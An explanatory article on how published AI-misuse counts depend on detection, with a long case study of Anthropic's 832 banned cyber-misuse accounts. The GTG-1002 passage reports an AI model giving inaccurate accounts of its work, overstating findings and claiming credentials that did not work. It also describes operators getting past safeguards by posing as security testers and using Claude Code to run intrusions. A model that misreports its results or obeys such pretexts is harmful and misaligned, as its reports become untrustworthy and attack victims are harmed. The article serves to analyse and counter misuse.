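# Inferring trends in malicious AI use from six-monthly data

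## What a six-monthly misuse figure measures

AI misuse figures are counts of the people or accounts that an organization has caught using an AI model to do harm, or of the incidents it has recorded. The harm may be malware, a romance scam, a propaganda campaign or a break-in at a company's network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish such figures and case studies every few months. They publish some of this voluntarily and some because the law requires it, as with Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Other companies publish threat reports based on what they observe, including Verizon, whose annual study of data breaches included some of Anthropic's results in 2026. Public databases also record incidents, such as the crowdsourced AI Incident Database and a monitor kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

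Readers mostly look at changes in the figure. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reported that the share of riskier accounts among those Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse rose from 33% to 56% within a year. They took this as a sign that AI was making sophisticated attacks easier. They may be right, but many decisions affect whether and how a malicious user is counted in the published figure. Most of these decisions are made inside the company, and a change in any of them can change the figure.

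### From a malicious user to a published count

Someone who wants a model's help breaking into a company's network first chooses which model to use, and nobody else sees that choice. Some models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them and run them where the maker can't monitor their use. A company that serves its model over the internet can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these measures generally don't work once people have their own copies. Users can also switch off any filter that came with the model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was getting more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, but download counts don't show what people do with the copies.

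OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that illustrates how much a tally of banned accounts can miss. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway, as part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI banned one account, so the whole effort would add only one to the tally.

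If the user opens a Claude account instead, Anthropic's systems process every request but can't see the purpose behind it. A burglar and a hired security tester ask a model for many of the same things, so whether the user has broken a rule depends on what the company's usage policy prohibits. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several ways the company may notice the account. Classifiers, models trained or prompted to detect one type of violation, check traffic in real time. Another system summarizes individual exchanges and checks the summaries together for behavior that seems harmful only in aggregate. A threat-intelligence team looks for what the automatic systems miss, with the help of industry reports and hacker forums.

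A flag marks only a suspected violation. When Claude operates a computer for a user, for instance, Anthropic has people review the users flagged in the summaries, and penalizes them only if the reviewers confirm a violation. The reviewers see little of the activity on other accounts. The account on record may also belong to someone other than the person misusing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion crew that stole someone else's API key, the credential a program uses to call a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack further organizations.

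The next step is to classify the activity, which analysts do largely from what the user typed. For each account in their study, Guru and colleagues summarized the activity, matched it to ATT&CK (a public catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, kept by the nonprofit MITRE) and computed a risk score from 0 to 100. OpenAI acknowledges the weakness of such evidence. The messages of one Cambodian scam network implied hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

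Finally, someone decides what to publish. Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, which left 832 from a full year. For its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and told readers that they were not typical. By contrast, Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but Anthropic can ban people who have no malicious intent, for breaching commercial terms or connecting from an unsupported country. Some banned users had broken no rule, and 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals in those months succeeded. All these figures cover observed misuse, meaning misuse that a company detected, classified and chose to count or publish, and the largest also covers much else.

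### What would count as diffusion

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability to more actors, or to less skilled ones, because AI supplies it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of the falling cost of training models. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance, which is how capabilities diffuse. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level for the same money.

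The same distinction applies to people who only use models. A rising misuse figure tends to combine three developments. First, there may be more malicious users. Criminals may adopt Claude for the same reasons as other customers, and a service that doubles its customers will probably have more malicious users even if prevalence, the true share of users who are malicious, stays the same. This is diffusion only if the new users could not have done the harm otherwise. Second, the same users may do more harmful things than before. This is the performance effect, which is dangerous but does not spread the ability to anyone new. Third, and most worrying to people, unskilled users may do what only experts could do before. Anthropic asserts that this has happened. Its September 2026 report describes a hacktivist and various profit-seeking individuals who each sustained campaigns against several victims.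 Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

Establishing that last claim requires knowing how skilled the users already were and what they could have done without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Measuring it requires an experiment, or at least a comparison. By this standard, ChatGPT contributed little or nothing to the launch of the campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but the account would add one to a count of bans, the same as if the launch had depended entirely on ChatGPT.

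### Malicious users times inclusion probability

Epidemiologists miss cases in much the same way as AI companies do. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* represents this as a pyramid, with everyone who has symptoms at the bottom and the cases in the official statistics at the top. Cases drop out between levels because people never see a doctor, are misdiagnosed, or aren't reported. If a case has probability *x* of passing from one level to the next, multiplying the number of cases at the upper level by 1/*x* gives the number at the level below.

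The same arithmetic works for misuse. Say that a company flags half of the malicious accounts on its service, investigates 40% of those, confirms and classifies half of what it investigates, and puts half of the result into its report. These are invented numbers. The chance that a given malicious account ends up in the published data, its inclusion probability, is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Writing *N* for the number of malicious users in the period (one account each, for simplicity) and *p* for the inclusion probability, the count to expect is

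*C* = *N* × *p*

plus whatever innocent accounts have slipped in by mistake. For anyone who uses only open-weight models, *p* is zero, however many such people there are.

With 1,000 malicious users and an inclusion probability of 5%, the expected count is 50. Suppose it is 100 six months later. There may now be 2,000 malicious users, with the probability still at 5%. Or there may still be 1,000, with the probability now at 10%, which would happen if the company hired enough investigators to look into 80% of its flags instead of 40%. There may even be only 500, with the probability at 20%, in which case the count has doubled although the number of malicious users has halved.

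Wildlife counts suggest that this last possibility is plausible. In *The risks of learning*, Gervasi, Brøseth and colleagues (2014) simulated wardens who count occupied dens and return each year to every den they have found before. The simulated population shrank by 5% a year, but the count rose at first, with no increase in the wardens' effort, because they learned of new dens faster than the animals disappeared. The decline took between six and 13 years to show in the count. In *Accounting for Imperfect Detection Is Critical for Inferring Marine Turtle Nesting Population*, Pfaller, Bjorndal and colleagues (2013) found that recorded loggerhead turtle nests on a beach in Georgia rose by about 2% a year for 39 years. The patrols had switched from walking to driving, among other changes, and after correction for detection, the number of nesting females had stayed around 60 throughout.

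Like the wardens, AI companies learn from experience. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each operation in its September 2026 report to strengthen its safeguards, so it is reasonable to expect *p* to rise from one period to the next. The rise is not certain, because attackers, unlike turtles, try to avoid detection.

Using percentages avoids only part of the problem. If a company becomes twice as good at catching all malicious users, the share of riskier accounts among those it catches stays the same. But that share becomes misleading when riskier users become easier to catch than others. An example with 1,200 malicious users, 400 of them riskier, shows how different changes affect the published share.

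| What changed | Riskier users: number × *p* | Other users: number × *p* | Published share of riskier users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 × 10% = 40 | 800 × 10% = 80 | 33% |
| Detection doubles for everyone | 400 × 20% = 80 | 800 × 20% = 160 | 33% |
| 200 users turn riskier | 600 × 10% = 60 | 600 × 10% = 60 | 50% |
| Detection doubles for riskier users only | 400 × 20% = 80 | 800 × 10% = 80 | 50% |
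| The company counts half as many of the others | 400 × 10% = 40 | 800 × 5% = 40 | 50% |

The ratio of riskier to other accounts in the published data equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their inclusion probabilities. Companies have good reason to raise that second ratio, because they want to catch the worst actors first. Guru and colleagues report that, based on their analysis, Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. Other things being equal, this should raise the share of such actors in Anthropic's next count even if nobody's behavior changes.

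### Five explanations, two numbers

A change between two half-yearly figures can come about in five ways, alone or in any mixture:

1. Diffusion. AI has given a harmful ability to more people, or to less skilled ones.
2. Detection. The company has become better or worse at finding malicious accounts, or some types of them.
3. Rules and reporting. The company has altered what it forbids, how it classifies what it finds, what it publishes, or which months a figure covers.
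4. Turnover. Different people are in the data. One gang has left and a more dangerous one has arrived, and it was just as dangerous before it came.
5. Chance. Nothing has changed except luck.

Diffusion and turnover change *N*, or the mix of people within it, while detection and rules mainly change *p*. Chance makes the actual count differ from the expected one. With 1,000 users and *p* at 5%, the expected count is 50, and the counts for two half-years would usually differ by fewer than 20 if nothing else changed. A move from 50 to 60 would therefore be unremarkable, while a doubling would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But this calculation assumes that accounts are banned independently. OpenAI often bans accounts in clusters, and a single scam operation with 40 accounts could produce most of a doubling.

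Chance is thus the one explanation that the figures can sometimes go some way to excluding without outside help. For the rest, dividing one count by the other gives

*C*₂ / *C*₁ = (*N*₂ / *N*₁) × (*p*₂ / *p*₁)

and a reader who knows only the left-hand side can choose any value for one ratio on the right and find a value of the other to match. The difficulty does not go away when one looks at attacks in the world at large instead of accounts at one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows that recorded increases in the frequency of cyberattacks could reflect help from AI or could result from improved detection.

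Ecologists separate the number of animals from the chance of detecting them by collecting more than counts. The models in *spAbundance* (2023), a software package for estimating animal numbers, treat each count as a draw from a binomial distribution with *N* animals and detection probability *p*, and they require observers to survey at least some sites more than once. By revisiting the same animals, observers can estimate how many a single visit misses. Two half-years of bans are not repeat visits, because the population may have changed in between and the company has removed the accounts it counted. On the Georgia beach, Pfaller and colleagues used tags. Patrols met 399 of the 1,164 marked turtles again, and the pattern of those encounters allowed the researchers to estimate *p* separately. More half-yearly figures of the same kind would not solve the problem, because each new count adds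 another unknown *N* and *p*.

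## The claim to be tested: Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The rise from 33% to 56% comes from a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, which probably favored people who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them. The 832 accounts may well be more active and more dangerous than the typical banned account. This bias would distort the trend only if it changed between the two halves of the year.

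ATT&CK sorts what attackers do into tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data from it, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. Each technique has a number, such as T1566 for phishing or T1587 for developing capabilities, which in this study mostly meant writing malware. Guru and colleagues matched the accounts to version 18 of ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics. Since they used one version throughout, a revision of ATT&CK can't explain a difference between the two halves.

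Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Malware development was the most common purpose, with 560 accounts, and about 65% of accounts used Claude to disguise code or files. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. The catalogue has no number for handing a whole attack to an AI agent, which Guru and colleagues consider the most dangerous use.

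### How the risk score works

The score from 0 to 100 is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, signals from threat intelligence, efforts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of giving the harmful help requested; access through the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of the chat window |
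| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers; investigators' assessment of actual or potential consequences |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues use addition instead. Someone who sets out to write malware and succeeds, but has no known victim, might get zero for impact. Multiplication would give this person a total of zero, while addition still allows up to 70 points. They accept that the resulting score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A "medium risk" rating therefore does not mean that an account has a medium chance of doing damage.

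The score also doesn't isolate what AI contributed. Guru and colleagues present it as a way to assess how much AI helped, but an expert who used Claude Code for work they could easily have done alone would collect plenty of points. If diffusion were happening, with AI letting novices do the work of experts, the newcomers ought to score lower on skill, whereas an influx of experienced criminals would push scores up. The two groups may be hard to tell apart in practice, because Claude grades skill from the user's prompts and use of tools, and a novice's AI-assisted work can look professional.

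Some of the points also depend on Anthropic's own detection, because its safety classifiers feed directly into the impact part of the score. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier cut of the same data, lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind Anthropic's risk ratings. A more sensitive classifier could therefore bring more accounts into the study and also raise the scores of accounts that Anthropic would have caught anyway. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers in the autumn of 2025, during the second half of the study. Guru and colleagues do not state whether they used the same classifiers to score both halves.

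### The case for a real change

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six. That is an increase of 22.6 percentage points, or 1.7 times the earlier share.

Guru and colleagues argue that behavior changed. They saw more accounts asking for help with work inside victims' networks, which only a much smaller high-risk group had asked for before. Some of these users were specialists building tools to exploit software flaws or to control infected machines remotely. Others had low or moderate skill and were using Claude during live operations as well as to prepare for them. This last group is the study's best evidence of diffusion, but they give no figure for its size.

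The study acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise but doesn't estimate how much. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if riskier users had become about two and a half times as easy to catch relative to the others. Anthropic's own summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is a little more guarded than the study, describing the finding as "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

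Removing the points for skill, to test whether they were driving the scores, left the top six actors in the same order and barely changed the ranking of all 832 (rank correlation 0.96). That is reassuring about Claude's grading, but it doesn't show what the classifiers contributed. The type of access seems less likely to have affected the scores. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and those that used only the chat window, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is odd because the score gives extra points for coding agents, though chat users may have made up the difference elsewhere. Still, it suggests that moving from chat to Claude Code would not by itself have raised the scores much.

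The most alarming actor in the data is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025, around the midpoint of the study, and described its methods in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools, used it to target about 30 organizations, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work.

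GTG-1002 scored 100, which requires full marks on all three parts. Yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which was comparable to dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group was dangerous because of how it chained the techniques together, with an agent carrying out most of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this way of operating had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. That supports the claim of a real change, but the cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the practice has become.

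### What moved and what did not

The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, the most common techniques stayed much the same, and preparatory work predominated throughout. This doesn't refute the rise, since GTG-1002 shows that a dangerous actor can have an ordinary list of techniques. But the rise must lie in something other than the number of techniques.

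Guru and colleagues report a shift in the mix of attackers' activities. Account discovery, which means finding out what user accounts exist on a system, rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Because the first two usually happen after a break-in and the last two before it, Guru and colleagues infer that attackers are using AI at later stages of their operations. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, report the two increases without their sizes and argue that detection inside networks, which their employer Vectra AI sells, is becoming more relevant.

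It is unclear whether the reported changes are relative increases or percentage points, and the difference matters. Suppose that each half contained 416 accounts and that 30% of those in the first half used Claude for account discovery (an invented figure). If the 8.9% increase is relative, the share rose to 32.7%, or 11 more accounts. If it is in percentage points, the share rose to 38.9%, or 37 more accounts. Chance alone could easily move such a share by up to six points, so it could explain the smaller rise but probably not the larger one.

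The wording favors the relative reading. The study refers to an increase in "occurrences", and Anthropic writes in its summary that account discovery "rose 8.9%". The figures for stolen data partly support this reading too. Exfiltration techniques together made up 2.8% of the year's observations, so if the halves were of similar size, a single technique can't have gained 6.2 points as a share of all observations. But the share of accounts using it could still have risen by 6.2 points.

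A relative increase in occurrences also depends on how many accounts each half contains. If the second half had 9% more accounts than the first, it would show about 9% more account discovery even if nobody's behavior had changed. Guru and colleagues write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but the written study doesn't give the number of accounts in either half.

They also write that the growth in riskier accounts is concentrated among people using AI for some of the most harmful activities. Their examples are lateral movement, credential dumping (extracting stored passwords and other credentials) and web shells (scripts that give an attacker continuing control of a web server). Lateral movement can explain only part of the growth. In a half of 416 accounts, a rise of 22.6 percentage points is 94 accounts, and only 54 accounts in the entire year used Claude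 for lateral movement. Even if all 54 were in the second half and scored medium or higher, 40 would remain unexplained. Those 40 may have used Claude for credential dumping or web shells, but the study doesn't break those activities down by half.

### Could it be luck?

The headline rise is much easier to test against chance than the changes in techniques. Assume again that each half held 416 accounts, and that each account was an independent case. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two percentages is then

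1.96 × √(0.335 × 0.665 / 416 + 0.561 × 0.439 / 416) = 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points either way. The data would be compatible with an underlying rise of anywhere from 16 to 29 points, but not with no rise at all. The assumption of equal halves makes little difference. If the first half had only 200 accounts and the second had 632, the margin would be 7.6 points.

The weaker assumption is that the accounts are independent. Verizon calls the accounts in its version of the data "unique threat actors", and Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" more or less interchangeably, but one group can have many accounts. Anthropic spent ten days finding and banning the accounts of one such group, GTG-1002. Accounts from the same group tend to have similar scores, so ten of them may provide little more information than one.

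If clustering made each half equivalent to only 100 independent actors, the margin would widen to 13.4 points and the plausible rise would range from about 9 to 36 points, which still excludes zero. The range would reach zero only if each half were equivalent to about 35 independent actors, or one for every 12 accounts. That seems unlikely, so chance is a poor explanation of the rise. These margins account only for chance in which accounts turned up, not for the possibility that Anthropic looked harder for dangerous users in the second half.

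### What the cut-off does

The study sorts scores into low, medium, high and critical, so an account that gains a single point can cross from low to medium. The jump from 33.5% to 56.1% could therefore come from a modest increase in everyone's score as easily as from a large group of people becoming much more dangerous.

Suppose the scores in each half roughly follow a bell curve with the same spread. In the first half, 33.5% of accounts are above the cut-off, which puts the cut-off 0.43 standard deviations above that half's average. In the second half, 56.1% are above it, which puts it 0.15 standard deviations below that half's average. A rise of 0.58 standard deviations in the average would therefore account for the whole increase.

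The study does not report the standard deviation. If it were 12 points, the average score would have risen by about seven points out of 100. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher than those that did not. A seven-point rise would be meaningful if it reflected a change in what people were doing, but the impact part of the score alone is worth 30 points, so a change in how the classifiers score the same behavior could account for much of the increase.

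The choice of cut-off also affects how large the change looks. This cut-off is near the middle of the scores, where accounts are most concentrated, so a small shift in scores moves the most accounts across it. If the cut-off had been two standard deviations above the first half's average, the same shift would have raised the share of accounts above it from about 2% to 8%. A journalist could then have reported either that dangerous accounts had more than tripled or that more than nine in ten accounts were still below the cut-off. Comparing the average scores for the two halves would avoid this problem, but Guru and colleagues give only the full-year average, which was 46.8.

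### The 793 accounts in Verizon's report

Verizon received the data for 793 accounts, covering March 2025 to February 2026, and describes them in much less alarming terms. Fewer than 1% of the actors, or seven at most, were at high or critical risk, and the rest were at medium or low risk. Both descriptions can be true because nearly all the accounts that Guru and colleagues count as "medium or higher" are medium. Unless Anthropic changed its scoring between the two publications, the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% came almost entirely from a larger share of accounts being scored medium instead of low.

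Verizon also asked whether people were using AI for unusual techniques. For each technique in the data, its analysts counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE lists as using it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers carry out familiar techniques faster and at greater scale, while making them easier for less sophisticated people. The first part of this conclusion follows fairly directly from the counts. The second part is harder to establish from them, because the number of programs that use a technique doesn't show whether a particular user could have managed it without Claude.

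The published study has 39 more accounts than Verizon's version. In a footnote, Guru and colleagues explain that they gave Verizon 11 months of data and extended this to 12 for their own publication. The first 11 months averaged 72 accounts each, so the last month added only about half as many, although the authors describe the number of actors as growing. This may be because investigators had not finished with the latest cases. An account banned in March 2026 might have been left out because nobody had yet recorded enough detail about it. Some of the 39 may even date from earlier months, which would make the final month's count lower still.

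Unfinished cases could distort the trend in either direction. Complicated intrusions may take the longest to investigate, which would leave the second half with too few dangerous accounts and make the true rise larger than the published one. Or investigators may deal with the most dangerous cases first, as they seem to have done with GTG-1002, and leave a backlog of minor ones, in which case the published figures would overstate the rise.

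The possible effect of this is limited. If the two halves are equal in size, about 233 of the 416 accounts in the second half were at medium risk or above. If all 39 extra accounts belong to that half, the share without them would be between 52% (if all 39 were among the 233) and 62% (if none were), still far above 33.5%. For missing cases to account for the whole rise, the backlog would have to contain about 280 low-risk accounts and no riskier ones, which is almost four months' work at 72 accounts a month.

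## Separating a change in misuse from a change in detection

Better detection might explain the rise from 33% to 56%, which is hard to attribute to chance or unfinished investigations. Epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem, because a disease can seem to become more common when doctors adopt a more sensitive test. They have a formula that corrects the result for the test's errors. It applies equally well to AI misuse, but it requires a number that AI companies find very hard to measure.

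### From flags to prevalence

A detector's sensitivity (Se) is the share of malicious accounts that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of innocent accounts that it leaves alone. Write *q* for the prevalence of malicious accounts. Correctly flagged accounts then make up Se × *q* of all accounts. Innocent accounts make up 1 − *q* of the total, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − Sp of them. The flagged share is therefore

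*F* = Se × *q* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a service has a million accounts and 1,000 of them are malicious, a prevalence of 0.1%. The table shows what three detectors would flag.

| Detector | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 40%, specificity 99.99% | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 99.99% | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Sensitivity 40%, specificity 99.96% | 400 | 400 | 800 |

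A company that replaces the first detector with either the second or the third will report 60% more flags, although misuse has not changed. With the third, flags increase because the detector is worse. Its specificity is only 0.03 percentage points lower than the first's, but that is enough because innocent accounts outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, warned that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. Solving the equation above for *q* gives

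*q* = (*F* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first detector this is (0.0005 − 0.0001) / 0.3999, or 0.1%. For the second it is (0.0008 − 0.0001) / 0.6999, which is also 0.1%, so the false rise disappears. But an analyst who doesn't know the detector has improved, and still uses a sensitivity of 40%, will get 0.175% for the second. The correction then increases the false rise from 60% to 75%, because subtracting the same false positive rate from both figures makes the proportional change larger. An analyst comparing two half-years therefore needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each.

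Even an outsider can use the formula to rule out some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that some combinations give a prevalence below zero or above 100%, so they can't be right. For example, if a company flags 0.05% of its accounts and its detector is better than guesswork, an assumed specificity of 99.9% gives a negative prevalence. The true specificity must be at least 99.95%.

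Edwards and colleagues also show how much uncertainty the correction can add. In a survey in East Africa, 225 pregnant people took a rapid HIV test and 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate study checked a common rapid test against a laboratory method and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. With these values, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no HIV to a prevalence of over 9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because the separate study included only 32 people without HIV.

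Weak detectors make this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(Se + Sp − 1)². A detector with 40% sensitivity therefore gives a standard error about 1.75 times as large as one with 70% sensitivity, if both flag the same share of accounts. The paper is about language models that grade other models' answers, and it finds that researchers routinely report the grades without correcting them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the same formula applies to these graders. It also applies to Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which are themselves Claude models.

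### Why sensitivity is hard to know

A company can correct for false positives fairly easily by reviewing what it has flagged. Meta has reviewers check samples of the content it has acted on and decide whether each item broke the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the share that did, known as precision, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In the example above, such a review would reduce the 500 flags to 400 and the 800 to 700.

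Reviewing flagged accounts can't show how many malicious accounts the detector missed, so it can't measure the detector's sensitivity. For example, Facebook (2021) announced that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. It added that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, Facebook's own researchers estimated, in documents made public by the former employee Frances Haugen, that the company dealt with only 3–5% of the hate speech on its platform. Both figures can be correct because the 97% covers only hate speech that Facebook removed.

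The direct way to find missed cases is to search the unflagged accounts. At 40% sensitivity, the hypothetical service has 600 malicious accounts among 999,500 unflagged ones, or about one in 1,670. Reviewers would have to examine about 167,000 accounts to find 100 malicious ones. They might also miss some, because an attacker who fooled the classifier by posing as a security tester may fool a reviewer too.

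Another method takes less work and uses two detectors. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* considers the medical equivalent, in which doctors confirm a disease only in people who have tested positive at least once. Suppose a classifier catches 400 malicious accounts, investigators working from outside tips catch 300, and 120 accounts are on both lists. The classifier caught 120 of the investigators' 300, which suggests a sensitivity of 40%. This works only if the two methods miss accounts independently of each other. If quiet, competent attackers escape both, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too high. Anthropic's investigators and classifiers probably do overlap in this way, because Anthropic uses what its investigators find to improve the classifiers.

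### How much detection would have to change

Better detection could have raised the share of riskier accounts in the 832-account study only if it improved more for those accounts than for the others. We can use the odds to calculate how much more it would have had to improve.

Riskier accounts made up 33.5% of the accounts in the data in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second, so the odds that an account was riskier rose from 0.504 to 1.278, a factor of 2.54. If the true mix of malicious users stayed the same, riskier accounts must have become 2.54 times as likely to be included, relative to the rest. A smaller change in their relative likelihood of inclusion would explain part of the rise, as the table shows.

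| Increase in relative inclusion of riskier accounts | Second-half share if detection had stayed as it was |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| 1.25 times | 50.6% |
| 1.5 times | 46.0% |
| 2 times | 39.0% |
| 2.54 times | 33.5% |
| 3 times | 29.9% |

A factor of 1.5 would cut the real rise from 22.6 to 12.5 percentage points, and a factor of three would mean that the share of riskier users had fallen.

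A factor of 2.54 could come from several smaller improvements rather than one large one. If riskier accounts' chance of passing each of the four stages from the first flag to the match with ATT&CK rose by 26% relative to that of other accounts, the combined effect would be a factor of a little over 2.5. A company that decides to focus on its most dangerous users might easily change several stages at once.

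This has a limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. If more than 39% of the riskier accounts were already entering the data in the first half, their chance of inclusion could not have risen 2.54 times, and the other accounts' chance would have had to fall. The last stage probably had little room for improvement. People who carry out long, hands-on operations leave plenty of detail to match, so most of those Anthropic caught in the first half were probably included. The earlier stages may have had much more room, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell, and Anthropic may not know either.

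The number of accounts in each half would help explain the rise. If the number and mix of malicious users did not change, a rise due entirely to catching more of the riskier ones would leave about 50% more accounts in the second half than in the first (roughly 501 against 331). A rise due entirely to ignoring minor offenders would make the second half much smaller (about 311 against 521). Guru and colleagues describe the number of actors as growing, which is consistent with improved detection of riskier accounts but also with a real increase. A nearly equal split would count against both of these simple explanations.

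Guru and colleagues' best argument for a real change in misuse is that more accounts were asking for help with work inside victims' networks. But a classifier that had become better at recognizing such work would also catch more of these accounts, and would produce the same shift toward techniques like account discovery. Other safeguards may have pushed the figure down. Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware. A user stopped at the first request leaves less evidence and may get a lower score.

 

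Published totals can change by far more than 2.54 times within a year, as Anthropic's reports on child safety show.

### Anthropic's child-safety reports

US companies that learn of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. Anthropic has published its total number of reports for each of four six-month periods.

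| Period | Total | Unit | Detection methods Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash matching and classifiers |

The total rose 36-fold in 18 months. The largest jump, from 613 to 5,005, came in the half-year when Anthropic first mentioned classifiers. Classifiers can detect new abuse images, whereas hash matching only compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with the fingerprints of known ones. In a document covering the year to March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was still looking for adequate technology to detect new material. A reader might reasonably attribute most of that jump to classifiers.

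Anthropic broke down its 2026 figures by method, and they suggest that the classifier for new material does not explain most of the rise in reports. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports, the classifier produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking. (These add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the published total.) The total rose by 10,074 from the previous half-year, so the classifier can explain at most about a fifth of the rise, even if it found nothing in 2025. Hash matching, which Anthropic used throughout, went from 613 pieces of content to 12,614 reports within a year, a roughly 20-fold increase.

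Anthropic did not publish this breakdown for the second half of 2025. If classifiers found about 14% of the pieces then, as they did in 2026, they found some 680 of the 5,005 and hash matching found the other 4,300 or so. The hash-matching count alone would still be seven times the earlier figure.

The breakdown limits what the new detector can explain, but it doesn't show that misuse grew 20-fold. Claude gained many customers in this period. Anthropic may also have extended hash matching to more of its products or accepted looser matches. The list of known images can also grow, which makes hash matching more sensitive without any change to the software. NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Even a real increase in hash matches would not be evidence of capability diffusion, because the images were already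 circulating before anyone uploaded them to Claude.

The change of unit adds doubt. One report can cover several images, and a company can report the same image more than once, as OpenAI explains in its child-safety figures. In the first half of 2024, according to TechStory, OpenAI filed 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content, or 3.4 pieces per report. A year later it filed 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces, or almost exactly one piece per report, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a similar ratio for 2026. If Anthropic's ratio is also about one, its latest rise is threefold in either unit. If it is 3.4, the number of pieces rose about tenfold, and most of that increase does not show in the new unit.

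### How Amazon's scans inflated the US total

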